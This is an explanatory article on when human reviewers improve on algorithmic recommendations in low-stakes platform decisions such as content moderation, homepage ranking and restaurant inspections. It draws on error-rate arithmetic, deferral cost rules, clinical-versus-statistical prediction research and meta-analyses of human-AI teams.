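# Human judgement and algorithmic recommendation in low-stakes platform decisions

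## What is a low-stakes platform decision, and who can make it?

Online platforms and public agencies use algorithms to help make many of their routine decisions. A news site has to order the stories on its homepage, and software can rank them by how likely each reader is to click. A social network has to decide whether to remove a post that looks like spam, and a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes) can estimate the probability that it is spam. A city health department has more restaurants than inspectors, and a formula based on past violations can suggest which restaurant to inspect next.

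For each case, the algorithm produces a recommendation, which is a proposed action. It often comes with a confidence score, the algorithm's estimate of the probability that the case belongs to a class such as "breaks the rules". A person may accept the recommendation or override it by choosing a different action, but sometimes no person reviews the case. The decider is the person or system whose choice takes effect.

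### Cost, reversibility and volume

A low-stakes decision is one where a single error does little harm and someone can usually reverse it, though the total harm over many cases may be large. For example, a reader scrolls past a dull story at the top of the page, an author is annoyed when a harmless post disappears, or an inspector wastes a morning visiting a clean kitchen.

In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines stakes more precisely as low when no small group of decisions matters much and people care only about average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In the formal version, ρ is the most that any one decision can gain or lose, and k is the number of decisions made before the system can learn from a given one. The goal is that after T decisions the system's total shortfall, compared with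 a system that does what people want, is no more than a constant times ρk√T. After a million decisions √T is only a thousand, so the bound on the average shortfall per decision keeps shrinking. Christiano can derive such a bound only under simplifying assumptions that neural networks do not meet, but he expects something close to it to hold for them anyway. The bound means little unless ρk, the damage that the system can do before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake. The operator therefore has to find and correct errors fairly soon, even if each one does little harm.

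In its letter to shareholders about 2024, Amazon calls a decision a two-way door if it can be reversed with few or no consequences, and says it wants staff to make such decisions quickly and locally. One-way doors, which are hard or impossible to reverse, call for more method. An editor can undo a change to a homepage in a minute. Meta lets people appeal against removals from Facebook and Instagram except where there are extreme safety concerns, and restores what it removed wrongly, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. But many of these decisions can be reversed only for a limited time. Restoring a post about tonight's concert on Monday is no use, and an inspector who skipped a dirty kitchen can correct the mistake next week only if nobody has fallen ill in the meantime.

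Platforms also make these decisions in very large numbers. In the third quarter of 2025, people produced hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram. Meta removed less than 1% of them, and less than 0.1% by mistake, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). For scale, 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta acted on 366 million items of spam, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. If nine in ten of those actions were right, which is roughly the overall rate Meta reported later that year, some 37 million were wrong. This figure is only illustrative, because accuracy differs between kinds of content. Meta's *False Positive Volume* describes how the company avoids this shortcut by estimating mistakes for narrower subsets and adding them up.

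Volume also affects how far a mistake spreads. A moderator's mistakes affect only the cases that moderator handles, whereas a fault in shared software affects every case that passes through it. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals for what Meta, in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), called a very brief period. Volume multiplies the benefits too when an algorithm is better than the people it replaces. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) argue that government agencies regularly put cases in the wrong order, visiting or treating people who gain little while others wait. Software that orders them better can run repeatedly at low cost without getting worse. Their examples include workplace safety inspections. Restaurant inspections, where Boston has tried the idea, involve the same choice of which cases to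 take first.

The harm from a mistaken decision also depends on whom it affects. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends two accounts for three days on suspicion of spam. One belongs to someone who posts photographs of garden birds as a hobby, and the other to a bakery that takes its orders through the platform and loses three days of sales. The two confidence scores may be identical, because a score estimates how likely a violation is, not how much harm a mistake would do. A platform that sorts decisions only by type, or only by score, will therefore treat the two accounts alike. The bakery's case barely counts as "low-stakes", and legislators have set their own rules for decisions that seriously affect a person. Account suspensions have also begun to get separate scrutiny. In the second half of 2025, the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, agreed for the first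 time to examine how the company disables accounts.

### Five ways to divide the decision

Five arrangements recur across newsrooms, platforms and public agencies.

1. A person decides alone. An editor lays out the homepage from experience, or an inspector picks the next restaurant from a file of complaints.
2. A person decides with advice. The software ranks the restaurants, and the inspector reads the list and chooses.
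3. The algorithm decides and a person can veto. The software fills the homepage, and its order stands unless an editor steps in.
4. The algorithm decides and a person hears appeals. The software takes the post down at once, and a moderator sees it only if the author complains.
5. The algorithm decides alone. Nobody checks the order in which an app showed one user's feed on one morning.

An algorithm that gives an inspector a list of restaurants to visit is only advising, because no visit happens unless the inspector acts. An editor with a veto over an algorithm's homepage has to step in to change it, because the page is published anyway. Under a veto, human judgement therefore reaches only the cases that somebody notices. Appeals narrow it further, since users choose the cases. Authors have good reason to appeal when a platform removes a harmless post, but spammers won't complain when their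 posts stay up, so appeals bring in wrongful removals and hardly any missed spam.

Real systems mix these arrangements, usually by confidence score. Letting the algorithm decide the cases it is confident about and sending people the rest is usually called selective automation. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) cites a design of this kind by Riehle and colleagues, in which moderators can also overrule the software. Barnoy's own data come from the comment section of a US-based publisher, where the software chose whether to publish or hold each comment. In either case, professional moderators then made the final decision to publish or block it, so the algorithm controlled what readers saw only for the first minutes or hours.

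### Counting the errors

Judging whether a person improves on an algorithm requires a way to count mistakes. Suppose 100,000 posts arrive, 200 of them break a rule, and a classifier removes 165.

| | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 150 | 15 (wrongful removals) | 165 |
| Left up | 50 (missed violations) | 99,785 | 99,835 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

A wrongful removal, or false positive, is action against content that broke no rule. A missed violation is content that broke a rule and stayed up. Precision is the share of cases the system acted on that were violations, here 150 out of 165, or 91%. Recall is the share of all violations that the system acted on, here 150 out of 200, or 75%. The base rate is the share of violations among all cases before any screening, here 0.2%.

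These counts are imaginary, but two of the proportions are realistic. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. It also puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20% to 0.21%. Prevalence, an estimate of how often rule-breaking content appears on the platform, is only a stand-in for the base rate because it reflects what users still see after Meta has removed what it found.

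With a base rate this low, accuracy is a poor measure, because a system that removed nothing would classify 99.8% of the posts in the table correctly. Precision also falls as rule-breaking posts become rarer, even if the classifier is just as good at telling good posts from bad. In a quieter community where only 20 posts in 100,000 break the rule, the same classifier would catch 15 of them and still remove about 15 harmless posts, so its precision would fall from 91% to 50%. A comparison between a moderator and an algorithm is therefore fair only if both reviewed the same mix of cases.

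Precision and recall usually trade off against each other. If a platform lowers the confidence score at which it removes posts, it catches more violations but also removes more harmless posts. Meta did the opposite in January 2025, when it loosened its moderation. EMARKETER reports that mistaken takedowns then fell by half, while total removals, including those for hateful content and bullying, fell by as much as half. Halving removals at the same precision would also halve wrongful removals, so the drop in mistakes is no evidence that Meta judged posts more accurately. Social Media Today objected that less enforcement means more harm, but Meta reported that the amount of rule-breaking content was largely unchanged in most areas. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) reached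 the same conclusion about medicine, where doctors and formulas seemed to differ mainly in how readily they classified a patient as ill.

All of these measures depend on someone knowing which posts break the rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label a sample of the content the company acted on, sometimes with two people on an item and a third to break ties. When Meta changed its reviewer training in 2025, its estimates for nudity and bullying rose. The company said this was largely because the training changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Other people might judge the same posts differently. Barnoy analysed survey answers from 863 registered users who had judged real comments in five categories, including hate speech and personal attacks. The users chose to allow roughly two-thirds of the comments. By their standard, many removals that professional moderators consider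 correct would be wrongful.

The table works well enough for inspections, where a visit that finds nothing corresponds to a wrongful removal. It doesn't work for the order of stories on a homepage, because no story is the right one to lead with. Comparing editors with algorithms there requires another measure, such as what readers click on or what they know afterwards.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

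Psychologists were debating expert judgement and formulas long before platforms existed. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert who weighs up a case mentally predicts better than a formula that combines the facts mechanically. About 20 comparisons existed by then, and the formula did at least as well in every one, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). In the earliest, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess simply counted favourable and unfavourable factors, from a list of 21, for 3,000 Illinois parolees. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases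 undecided. Grove and Meehl also summarise a later review of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly better in 64 and the expert in 8, with a gap about as large as that between hit rates of 60% and 50%; the other 64 were close to a draw. The experts had more information than the formula in most of these studies, and the eight in which they did better had nothing obvious in common. A second review, which the computer scientist Recht (2025) cites in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, was slightly more favourable to the experts. Of its 48 predictions, 52% favoured statistics, 10% favoured clinical judgement and 38% were comparable.

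Meehl's best-known example nevertheless favours the expert. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero, while a formula that doesn't account for broken legs still gives 90%. Meehl granted that experts notice such things, but asked how often they are right when they say that a case is different. Recht explains why experts so seldom do better than the formula. If cases are sorted into groups that look identical in the data, the prediction with the best average score in each group depends only on how often the outcome occurs there, and past counts estimate that well as long as the future resembles the past. So the formula does better almost by definition when there are few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable and only the average matters. Low-stakes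 platform decisions often meet those conditions, especially the last, since calling a decision low-stakes already implies that the average is what matters. A person can then improve on the formula only by knowing facts that never reached the data, such as the broken leg, or by noticing changes in the world that the past counts do not yet reflect. Using both methods still requires a choice when they disagree. Grove and Meehl point out that when a committee and an equation disagree about an applicant to dental school, nobody can both admit and reject the applicant. Likewise, a platform must either keep a post up or take it down, and a person who can override an algorithm helps only if the overrides are right more often than the recommendations they replace.

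## When can a person improve on an algorithm's recommendation?

In a yes-or-no decision, overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right. A moderator who overrides a wrong recommendation removes one error, because the only alternative is the right action, and one who overrides a correct recommendation adds one. Accepting a recommendation doesn't change the number of errors. If a moderator makes N overrides and a share q of them are right, the number of errors changes by N(1 − 2q), which is negative only when q is above one half.

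Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions about posts and gets 100 wrong. A moderator reads every post and overrides 150 of the decisions. Sixty of these overrides fix an error and 90 create one, so errors rise from 100 to 130. The moderator overrides 60% of the wrong decisions and only 10% of the correct ones, a ratio of six to one. But because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, the ratio would have to exceed nine to one for the overrides to reduce errors. If the software improved to 20 errors in 1,000, the ratio would have to exceed 49 to one, so a moderator who had been reducing errors could start adding them even if their judgement stayed the same.

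The one-half threshold applies only when both kinds of error do equal harm. If a missed violation does three times as much harm as a wrongful removal, taking down posts that the software would have left up reduces harm as long as more than a quarter of those overrides are right. Restoring posts that the software would have removed reduces harm only if more than three-quarters of those overrides are right. If the moderator can also label a post or limit its reach, an override may replace one wrong action with another, so overrides help only if they fix more errors than they create.

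### What a person can add

The most obvious advantage a person can have is information that the algorithm lacks. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models an algorithm that classifies each post only by its type, a set of extracted features such as whether the post contains a sensitive word. With more data, the algorithm can learn how harmful posts of that type are on average, but not which ones are harmful. A human reviewer in the model sees the true harm of the individual post. Real reviewers make mistakes, but they can still see details of a post that its type leaves out.

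*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six large language models that could also process images. The task was to classify 1,500 short videos for advertisers who want to avoid certain subjects. The models sometimes missed context: two classified a video about a lawn-care company, titled "grass dealer", as drug content, and all six did the same with a Japanese video about caffeine addiction. These models are now well out of date, and a better one could use the context they missed, because it was in the videos. But even a better model could not use a fact that nobody recorded, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

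A person may also pursue a goal that nobody gave the algorithm. Software that ranks stories by expected clicks will put a celebrity divorce above a council election. An editor who swaps them loses clicks but may be doing what the publisher wants. Ludwig and colleagues explain that deciders usually leave their objectives implicit, which makes it hard to know whether an algorithm has served them better. Economists call this the omitted-payoffs problem. People can excuse any bad override by citing an unstated goal, so the argument is more convincing when the publisher has named the goal beforehand. But once a publisher can state and measure a goal, engineers can often build it into the algorithm, so a person's advantage lasts longest for goals that are hard to write down or that change faster than the software.

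A person with no better information than an algorithm, and the same goals, can still improve on its recommendations by making different mistakes. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose an eye disease caused by diabetes. Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and an algorithm about 4%, but dividing the photographs between them reduced the error rate to roughly 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the photographs and far more than its average on a small set, which could go to the doctors. Part of the gain came from using the effort saved on the easy photographs to have more doctors review each of the others, so a second look by a single moderator would probably achieve less. The method also depends on knowing in advance which cases to hand over. On Levi and colleagues'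 videos, the human reviewer and the models also made different mistakes. All six models correctly flagged a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, that the reviewer had passed, while only the reviewer recognised a video of someone in a furry costume telling a story as children's content.

### How that value is lost

Two competent reviewers often disagree about the same case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, measured the effect of this disagreement using reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They predicted each paper's average score from judgements on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. When the judgements were averaged over a paper's reviewers, usually three or four, the typical error was below 0.50 points on a ten-point scale. With one reviewer's judgements, it was about 0.7, roughly the same as when a statistical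 model used scores from an LLM, GPT-5-mini. Adding the reviewer's judgements on just two aspects to the LLM's scores gave a smaller error than using the reviewer's ten judgements alone. An LLM had extracted the reviewers' judgements from their written reviews, so the exact figures are only a guide, but they suggest that a lone reviewer's opinion is better used to supplement a decent recommendation than to replace it.

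Algorithmic advice can make a person's judgement worse when both rely on the same evidence, because the person may count that evidence twice and become overconfident. Suppose a moderator starts at even odds on whether a post is spam, then notices a suspicious link that makes spam three times as likely as not, a probability of 75%. The software flags the post, also at 75%, because of the same link. A moderator who treats the flag as independent evidence multiplies the odds to nine to one and becomes 90% sure, although the flag adds no new information. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a model around this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. In their model, the benefit of advice is the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge, minus a penalty for using the advice badly.

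Whether advice helps depends on how much the person's knowledge overlaps with the AI system's. If there is little overlap, even a person who counts the shared evidence twice gains from the advice. With moderate overlap, a strong AI system improves the person's decisions and a weak one makes them worse. If the overlap is large, advice never produces the best result, and the organisation should let either the person or the AI system decide alone. Amin and colleagues also find that if AI keeps improving while people get no better at using it, letting the AI decide alone eventually gives the best result at every level of overlap. This finding assumes that people never learn to discount repeated evidence, but it fits the arithmetic of overrides, since people must be more selective about overriding the AI as its errors become rarer.

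Advice can also reduce effort, even in someone who reasons perfectly. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a person who receives advice, decides how much further investigation is worth the effort, and then acts. They prove that if the truth has only two possible states, such as "breaks the rule" and "does not", advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision, even though the person may investigate less. With three or more states, advice can lower it. In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who may be at low risk, severely ill or likely to be harmed by the treatment. Advice can make the doctor sure enough to stop testing when further tests would have been useful. The doctor has only two options, so the same problem can affect a moderator who either removes a post or leaves it up, if posts fall into several kinds with different consequences.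 When advice can do harm, making it more informative can first lower the quality of decisions and then raise it.

The economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans model how an organisation that uses AI can keep people making an effort. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), describing their work, compares the danger of relying on AI to falling asleep at the wheel. In the model, the organisation gives authority over a decision to either a person or an AI system. The AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants. The person may have other preferences but can learn useful things about the case by working at it, and will do so only if the findings are likely to affect the outcome.

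For example, suppose a careful check takes 2 points' worth of a moderator's effort, a better decision is worth 10 points to the moderator, and the check leads to a better decision three times in ten. A moderator with authority expects to gain 3 points, which is more than the effort, and does the check. If the software decides and the moderator's findings count only one time in five, the expected gain falls to 0.6 points and the moderator skips the check. An organisation that needs the effort therefore has a reason to give the moderator authority, even though some decisions will then follow the moderator's preferences instead of its own. It may even prefer a less reliable AI system, because a very reliable one leaves the moderator little reason to check. This argument is theoretical and looks weakest for the smallest decisions. A moderator who handles hundreds of posts a day may care so little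 about each one that authority makes no difference, and the organisation may gain too little from the extra effort to give up control for it.

### When a review is worth its price

Human reviewers can be more accurate than a model, but they cost more. In Levi and colleagues' comparison, human review of 1,500 videos cost $974, or about 65 cents a video, while one of the two most accurate models cost about $28, or 2 cents a video. The reviewers had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.98, against 0.91. A senior colleague had set the standard by checking a sample of the reviews, so the reviewers' score partly measures agreement within one team. At larger scale, people cannot review everything. Lykouris and Weng cite 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer per month.

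A simple rule shows which posts deserve a reviewer. Let p be the confidence score for "breaks a rule", and let c be the cost of an error of either kind. If the machine removes the post, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and if it leaves the post up, it is wrong with probability p. It takes the safer action, so its expected loss is c × min(p, 1 − p), where "min" means the smaller of the two. A reviewer who is wrong with probability e has an expected loss of c × e, and the review itself has a price r. Review pays if

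c × min(p, 1 − p) > c × e + r,

or, dividing by c, if min(p, 1 − p) > e + r/c.

Here are the results for a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time and a review price of 0.15.

| Cost of an error (c) | Reviewer's expected loss plus price | Machine's largest possible expected loss | Review pays when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18 | 0.15 | never |
| 1 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 | 0.50 | between 0.25 and 0.75 |
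| 10 | 1.00 + 0.15 = 1.15 | 5.00 | between 0.115 and 0.885 |

When an error costs 0.30, even a perfect reviewer would only break even, and only on posts scored exactly 0.5. As errors become more expensive, the price of review matters less and the range of scores worth reviewing widens, but never beyond 0.10 to 0.90. Outside those limits the machine is more reliable than the reviewer, so sending posts to a person adds errors, however expensive errors are.

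The idea goes back to the computer scientist C. K. Chow, who published a version in 1970. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) presents it, each error counts as a loss of 1 and declining to decide as a fixed loss *c*, so the machine should decline to decide every case whose score lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. According to Lykouris and Weng, platforms typically automate decisions selectively in this way, removing posts that score above one threshold and leaving up those that score below a lower one.

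The rule depends on scores being calibrated, so that 80% of posts scored 0.8 are actually violations, and on reviewers being equally reliable on every post. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested what happens when such assumptions fail, using simulated reviewers and an algorithm that predicted which days the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. With a deliberately overconfident model, a rule based on its scores produced a loss of 1.48 per day, where one review counts as a loss of 1. Re-estimating the risk of error from the model's past mistakes reduced the loss to 0.57. The results were worse when they applied the original model to other rivers. It was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, depending on the site, yet the confidence rule sent only 8% to 36% of days to a reviewer. A moderation system could fail in the same way on a new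 kind of scam, since it may be confidently wrong about posts unlike any it has learned from.

Reviewers have to be more accurate than the model on the cases they receive. In Yu and colleagues' test, that meant being right at least 93% of the time. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered the system's accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. Many of the cases that are hard for the model are probably hard for real reviewers too. If the reviewer in the table were wrong on 30% of borderline posts, with c at 1, review would be worthwhile only for scores between 0.45 and 0.55. Reviewers' errors can also depend on what they know about the model. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians missed more cases when they learned that the AI had abstained from making a prediction.

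When one error is worse than the other, the review range shifts and changes width. Suppose a missed violation carries a loss of 10 and a wrongful removal a loss of 1, with the same 10% reviewer error and the same review price of 0.15. Without review, the machine should remove any post with a score above 1/11, or about 0.09. The reviewer's expected loss is 0.1 × (10p + 1 − p), and the same comparison as before gives a review range from about 0.03 to 0.39. A post with a score of 0.5 is therefore removed without review, while a post with a score of 0.05 goes to a person even though it is probably harmless.

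In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to moderation by LLMs. They set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, so even a perfect reviewer would be worth using only when the LLM's chance of being wrong exceeded 64%. A calibrated score for a yes-or-no judgement can't identify such posts, because the LLM gives the answer it rates as more likely, and its estimated chance of error therefore never exceeds 50%. Bachar and colleagues instead trained a separate program to predict the LLM's mistakes from several signals, including its stated confidence and whether it reported that the evidence or the rule was unclear. On about 900 text judgements by GPT-4o mini, 150 of them wrong, the best rule based on the model's own probabilities sent 331 to reviewers, while the trained program sent 148.

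Reported costs fell from $132 with the simpler rule to $38 with the trained program, compared with $127 with no review. But the formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, by leaving out the error's cost and then subtracting it as well. If each saving is counted once, the trained program's total is roughly $120 to $130, about the same as with no review, and the simpler rule's is more than $200. Better error prediction therefore saved reviewers a lot of time, but at these prices the reviews themselves produced almost no net saving.

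Whether a post is worth reviewing can also change from hour to hour. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that when experts have limited capacity, the downside of consulting them depends on how many cases are already waiting. Lykouris and Weng's rule therefore sends a post to reviewers only if the review is expected to prevent more harm than lengthening the queue would cause. The same post might deserve a review on a quiet morning but not during a flood of spam.

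They also object to choosing posts for review only because their average expected harm is close to the borderline. For example, posts that are equally likely to do 0.1 units of harm or 0.1 units of good are exactly borderline, but a perfect reviewer would save only 0.05 units per post. Suppose posts of another type do 1 unit of good 95% of the time and 10 units of harm the other 5%. The platform should leave these up if it can't check them, but reviewing them would save 0.5 units per post, ten times as much. A platform that sends reviewers only the posts it is least sure how to classify will spend their time on the first type, where review helps less.

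### Choosing which parts of a case to examine

Reviewers can examine just part of a case. Tan and colleagues worked out which of the ten aspects of a conference paper a person should assess when an LLM has already assessed them all. In the simplest version of their method, the value of asking a person about an aspect is β² × Var(h), where h is the part of the human judgement that the LLM's scores do not predict, Var(h) is how much h varies between papers, and β is how strongly h predicts the outcome. If the LLM always scores clarity one point too high, a person can add little by assessing it, because software can subtract the point. A person can add much more on originality if the LLM gives nearly every paper the same score for it.

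The typical error in predicting a paper's average score was 0.475 points when GPT-5-mini's scores were combined with human judgements on only three aspects, and 0.481 with human judgements on all ten. Choosing two or three aspects at random increased the error by 0.08 to 0.17 points, and choosing those on which the person and the LLM seemed most likely to disagree increased it by a similar amount. The best three aspects were the same for every paper (the evidence for its claims, its originality and its significance), so a fixed checklist did as well as calculating the best aspects for each paper. Tan and colleagues make no claim about time saved, since a reviewer still has to read the paper.

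The method can overlook subjects that rarely come up. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed ethics, so human judgements on it hardly varied and the rule never chose it. Tan and colleagues recommend that an organisation decide in advance which subjects a person must always examine. Doing this for ethics added one question per paper and made almost no difference to accuracy. A moderation team might do the same for threats of violence, which are rare but serious.

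Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, consider an algorithm that picks out a few facts about each case for a person to consider, rather than making a recommendation. They tested this on data about some 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, with simulated readers. Choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the readers' loss by more than half compared with always showing the same facts. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price, because a true fact can mislead someone who doesn't ask why the algorithm chose to show it. Tan and colleagues found no such benefit for papers, probably because the same few broad aspects matter for most of them, whereas what is unusual about a home varies. Moderation is probably more like the homes, since the most useful detail may be the account's age in one case and a linked page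 in another, but neither team tested it.

### Measuring the value that people add

To know whether a person adds value, an organisation has to know how the decisions would have turned out without that person. The most reliable method is to assign cases at random to the algorithm alone, the person alone, or the person with the algorithm's recommendation, so that each group gets a similar mix of cases. Complementarity means that the third group does better than both of the others. If the organisation compares the third group only with the person alone, it may credit the combination with gains that the algorithm would have achieved by itself.

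Trials are well suited to low-stakes decisions because errors do little harm and cases are plentiful. By a standard calculation, about 1,800 cases in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 13%. A trial also shows how people respond to recommendations, which, as Ludwig and colleagues point out, can't be learned from records that predate the algorithm.

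Where random assignment is impractical, an organisation can audit a sample of past decisions. To apply the override rule to the 1,000 posts above, auditors need to re-judge only the 150 overrides, since accepted recommendations do not affect the comparison. To find the 40 errors that the moderator let through, they would have to sample the other 850 as well. The auditors should not know who or what made each decision, because that knowledge could influence them. Random samples are inefficient when violations are rare. At a base rate of 0.2%, 1,000 posts will contain about two violations, so auditors do better to sample high-scoring posts more heavily and adjust the totals afterwards. Appeals cannot replace an audit sample because users choose which decisions to appeal.

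Auditors can re-judge a post whether or not the platform removed it. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes labels that people assign, which do not depend on the decision, from outcomes in the world, which often do. For example, a court never finds out whether a defendant it kept in jail would have come back for trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain this selective labels problem and notes that it arises wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out. Restaurant inspections have the same problem, because a city learns about violations only in the kitchens its inspectors visit.

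Suppose inspectors chose 100 restaurants and found serious violations in 45. An algorithm would have chosen a different 100, of which the inspectors visited 60 and found violations in 30. Nobody knows how many of the other 40 had violations, so the total for the algorithm's list could be anywhere from 30 to 70, and we can't tell from the records which list was better. We can't assume that violations were as common in the unvisited restaurants as in the visited ones, which would give the algorithm 50, because the inspectors may have skipped those 40 knowing that the kitchens were clean. The comparison is supposed to measure that kind of knowledge.

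*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) presents a formal method for this problem, which gives a range of possible results when deciders may have seen something that the records lack. The method gives a single figure only if we assume that the decider's choice was unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded facts, and that every kind of case had some chance of being selected.

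A city can narrow the range by sending inspectors to a small random share of the restaurants they would otherwise skip. Lykouris and Weng's system similarly sends reviewers some posts mainly so that the algorithm can learn from their labels. Each such visit or review takes attention away from cases where it might have done more good. When errors do little harm, this loss is usually small, and without these checks the organisation cannot test its guesses about the cases nobody looks at.

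## What do people do when they are shown a recommendation?

People who are shown an algorithm's recommendation usually decide better than people working alone, but on average they do worse than either the person or the algorithm alone, whichever is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They searched three databases, found 5,126 papers, and kept the 74 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Those papers included 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

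### The average over many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments with different measures on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. On average, people working with an algorithm scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the algorithm (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A gap of 0.23 is small by convention, and the results varied a great deal between experiments.

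The effect of combining a person with an algorithm differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. In about 85% of the comparisons, people chose from a fixed set of options, as a moderator does when keeping or removing a post. In these, the combination scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination scored 0.19 above the better of the two, but only 34 comparisons were of this kind and chance could explain the gain.

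Relative ability mattered more. Where people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination improved on both, by 0.46 over the people. Where the AI did better alone, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One team ran the same experiment on several tasks, with an AI system that was right 73% of the time on both of these:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
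| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people gained 14 points from the advice but still changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On the birds, people caught most of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is a hypothesis, since nobody assigned people at random to be better or worse than the AI, and the two tasks also differ in other ways. However, the arithmetic of overrides also supports it.

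Most of the AI in these experiments was an older kind that classifies or predicts. The losses may also have been shrinking, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, because the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. The same three researchers have since studied generative AI, which produces text or images. Their *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents find new experiments, extract the numbers and update the averages. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI scored 0.53 above people alone, but 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The 0.35 figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone, and it falls to 0.20 without the outliers. The direction is the same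 as before, so newer AI has not removed the problem. However, the system accepts only peer-reviewed experiments, so most of the models in it are probably well behind current ones.

Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, although the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. The average loss also has clear exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, did better than GPT-4o alone. The researchers credit people's skill in getting information from the model, checking it for errors and relying on it to the right degree. A moderator who sees only a flag and a score has much less information to work with.

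### How accuracy changes with the AI's confidence

An average over all cases doesn't show which ones a person helps with. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured people's accuracy at each level of AI confidence and used the results to decide who should handle which cases. Their participants fact-checked statements from a database of claims based on Wikipedia. Of the 41,969 statements, 65.4% were true. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers then calibrated these estimates.

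Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true, as shown to a person, and let V(x) be the chance that the person then classifies the statement correctly. Someone who simply followed the AI would answer "true" when x was above 0.5 and "false" when it was below, and would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The person improves on the AI where V(x) is higher than this, and the AI should decide alone where V(x) is lower. People who used all their information correctly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy it.

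To estimate V(x), Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 people in July 2024 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each judged 30 statements and could look things up online. They saw the AI's probability before answering and the correct answer afterwards, and earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. Three points on the estimated curve show its shape:

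| Probability shown (x) | Person's accuracy, V(x) | Accuracy from following the AI | Better decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% | AI |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% | Person |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% | AI |

People did better than the AI when x was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range. Overall they were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI, because their gains where the AI was uncertain and their losses where it was confident nearly cancelled out.

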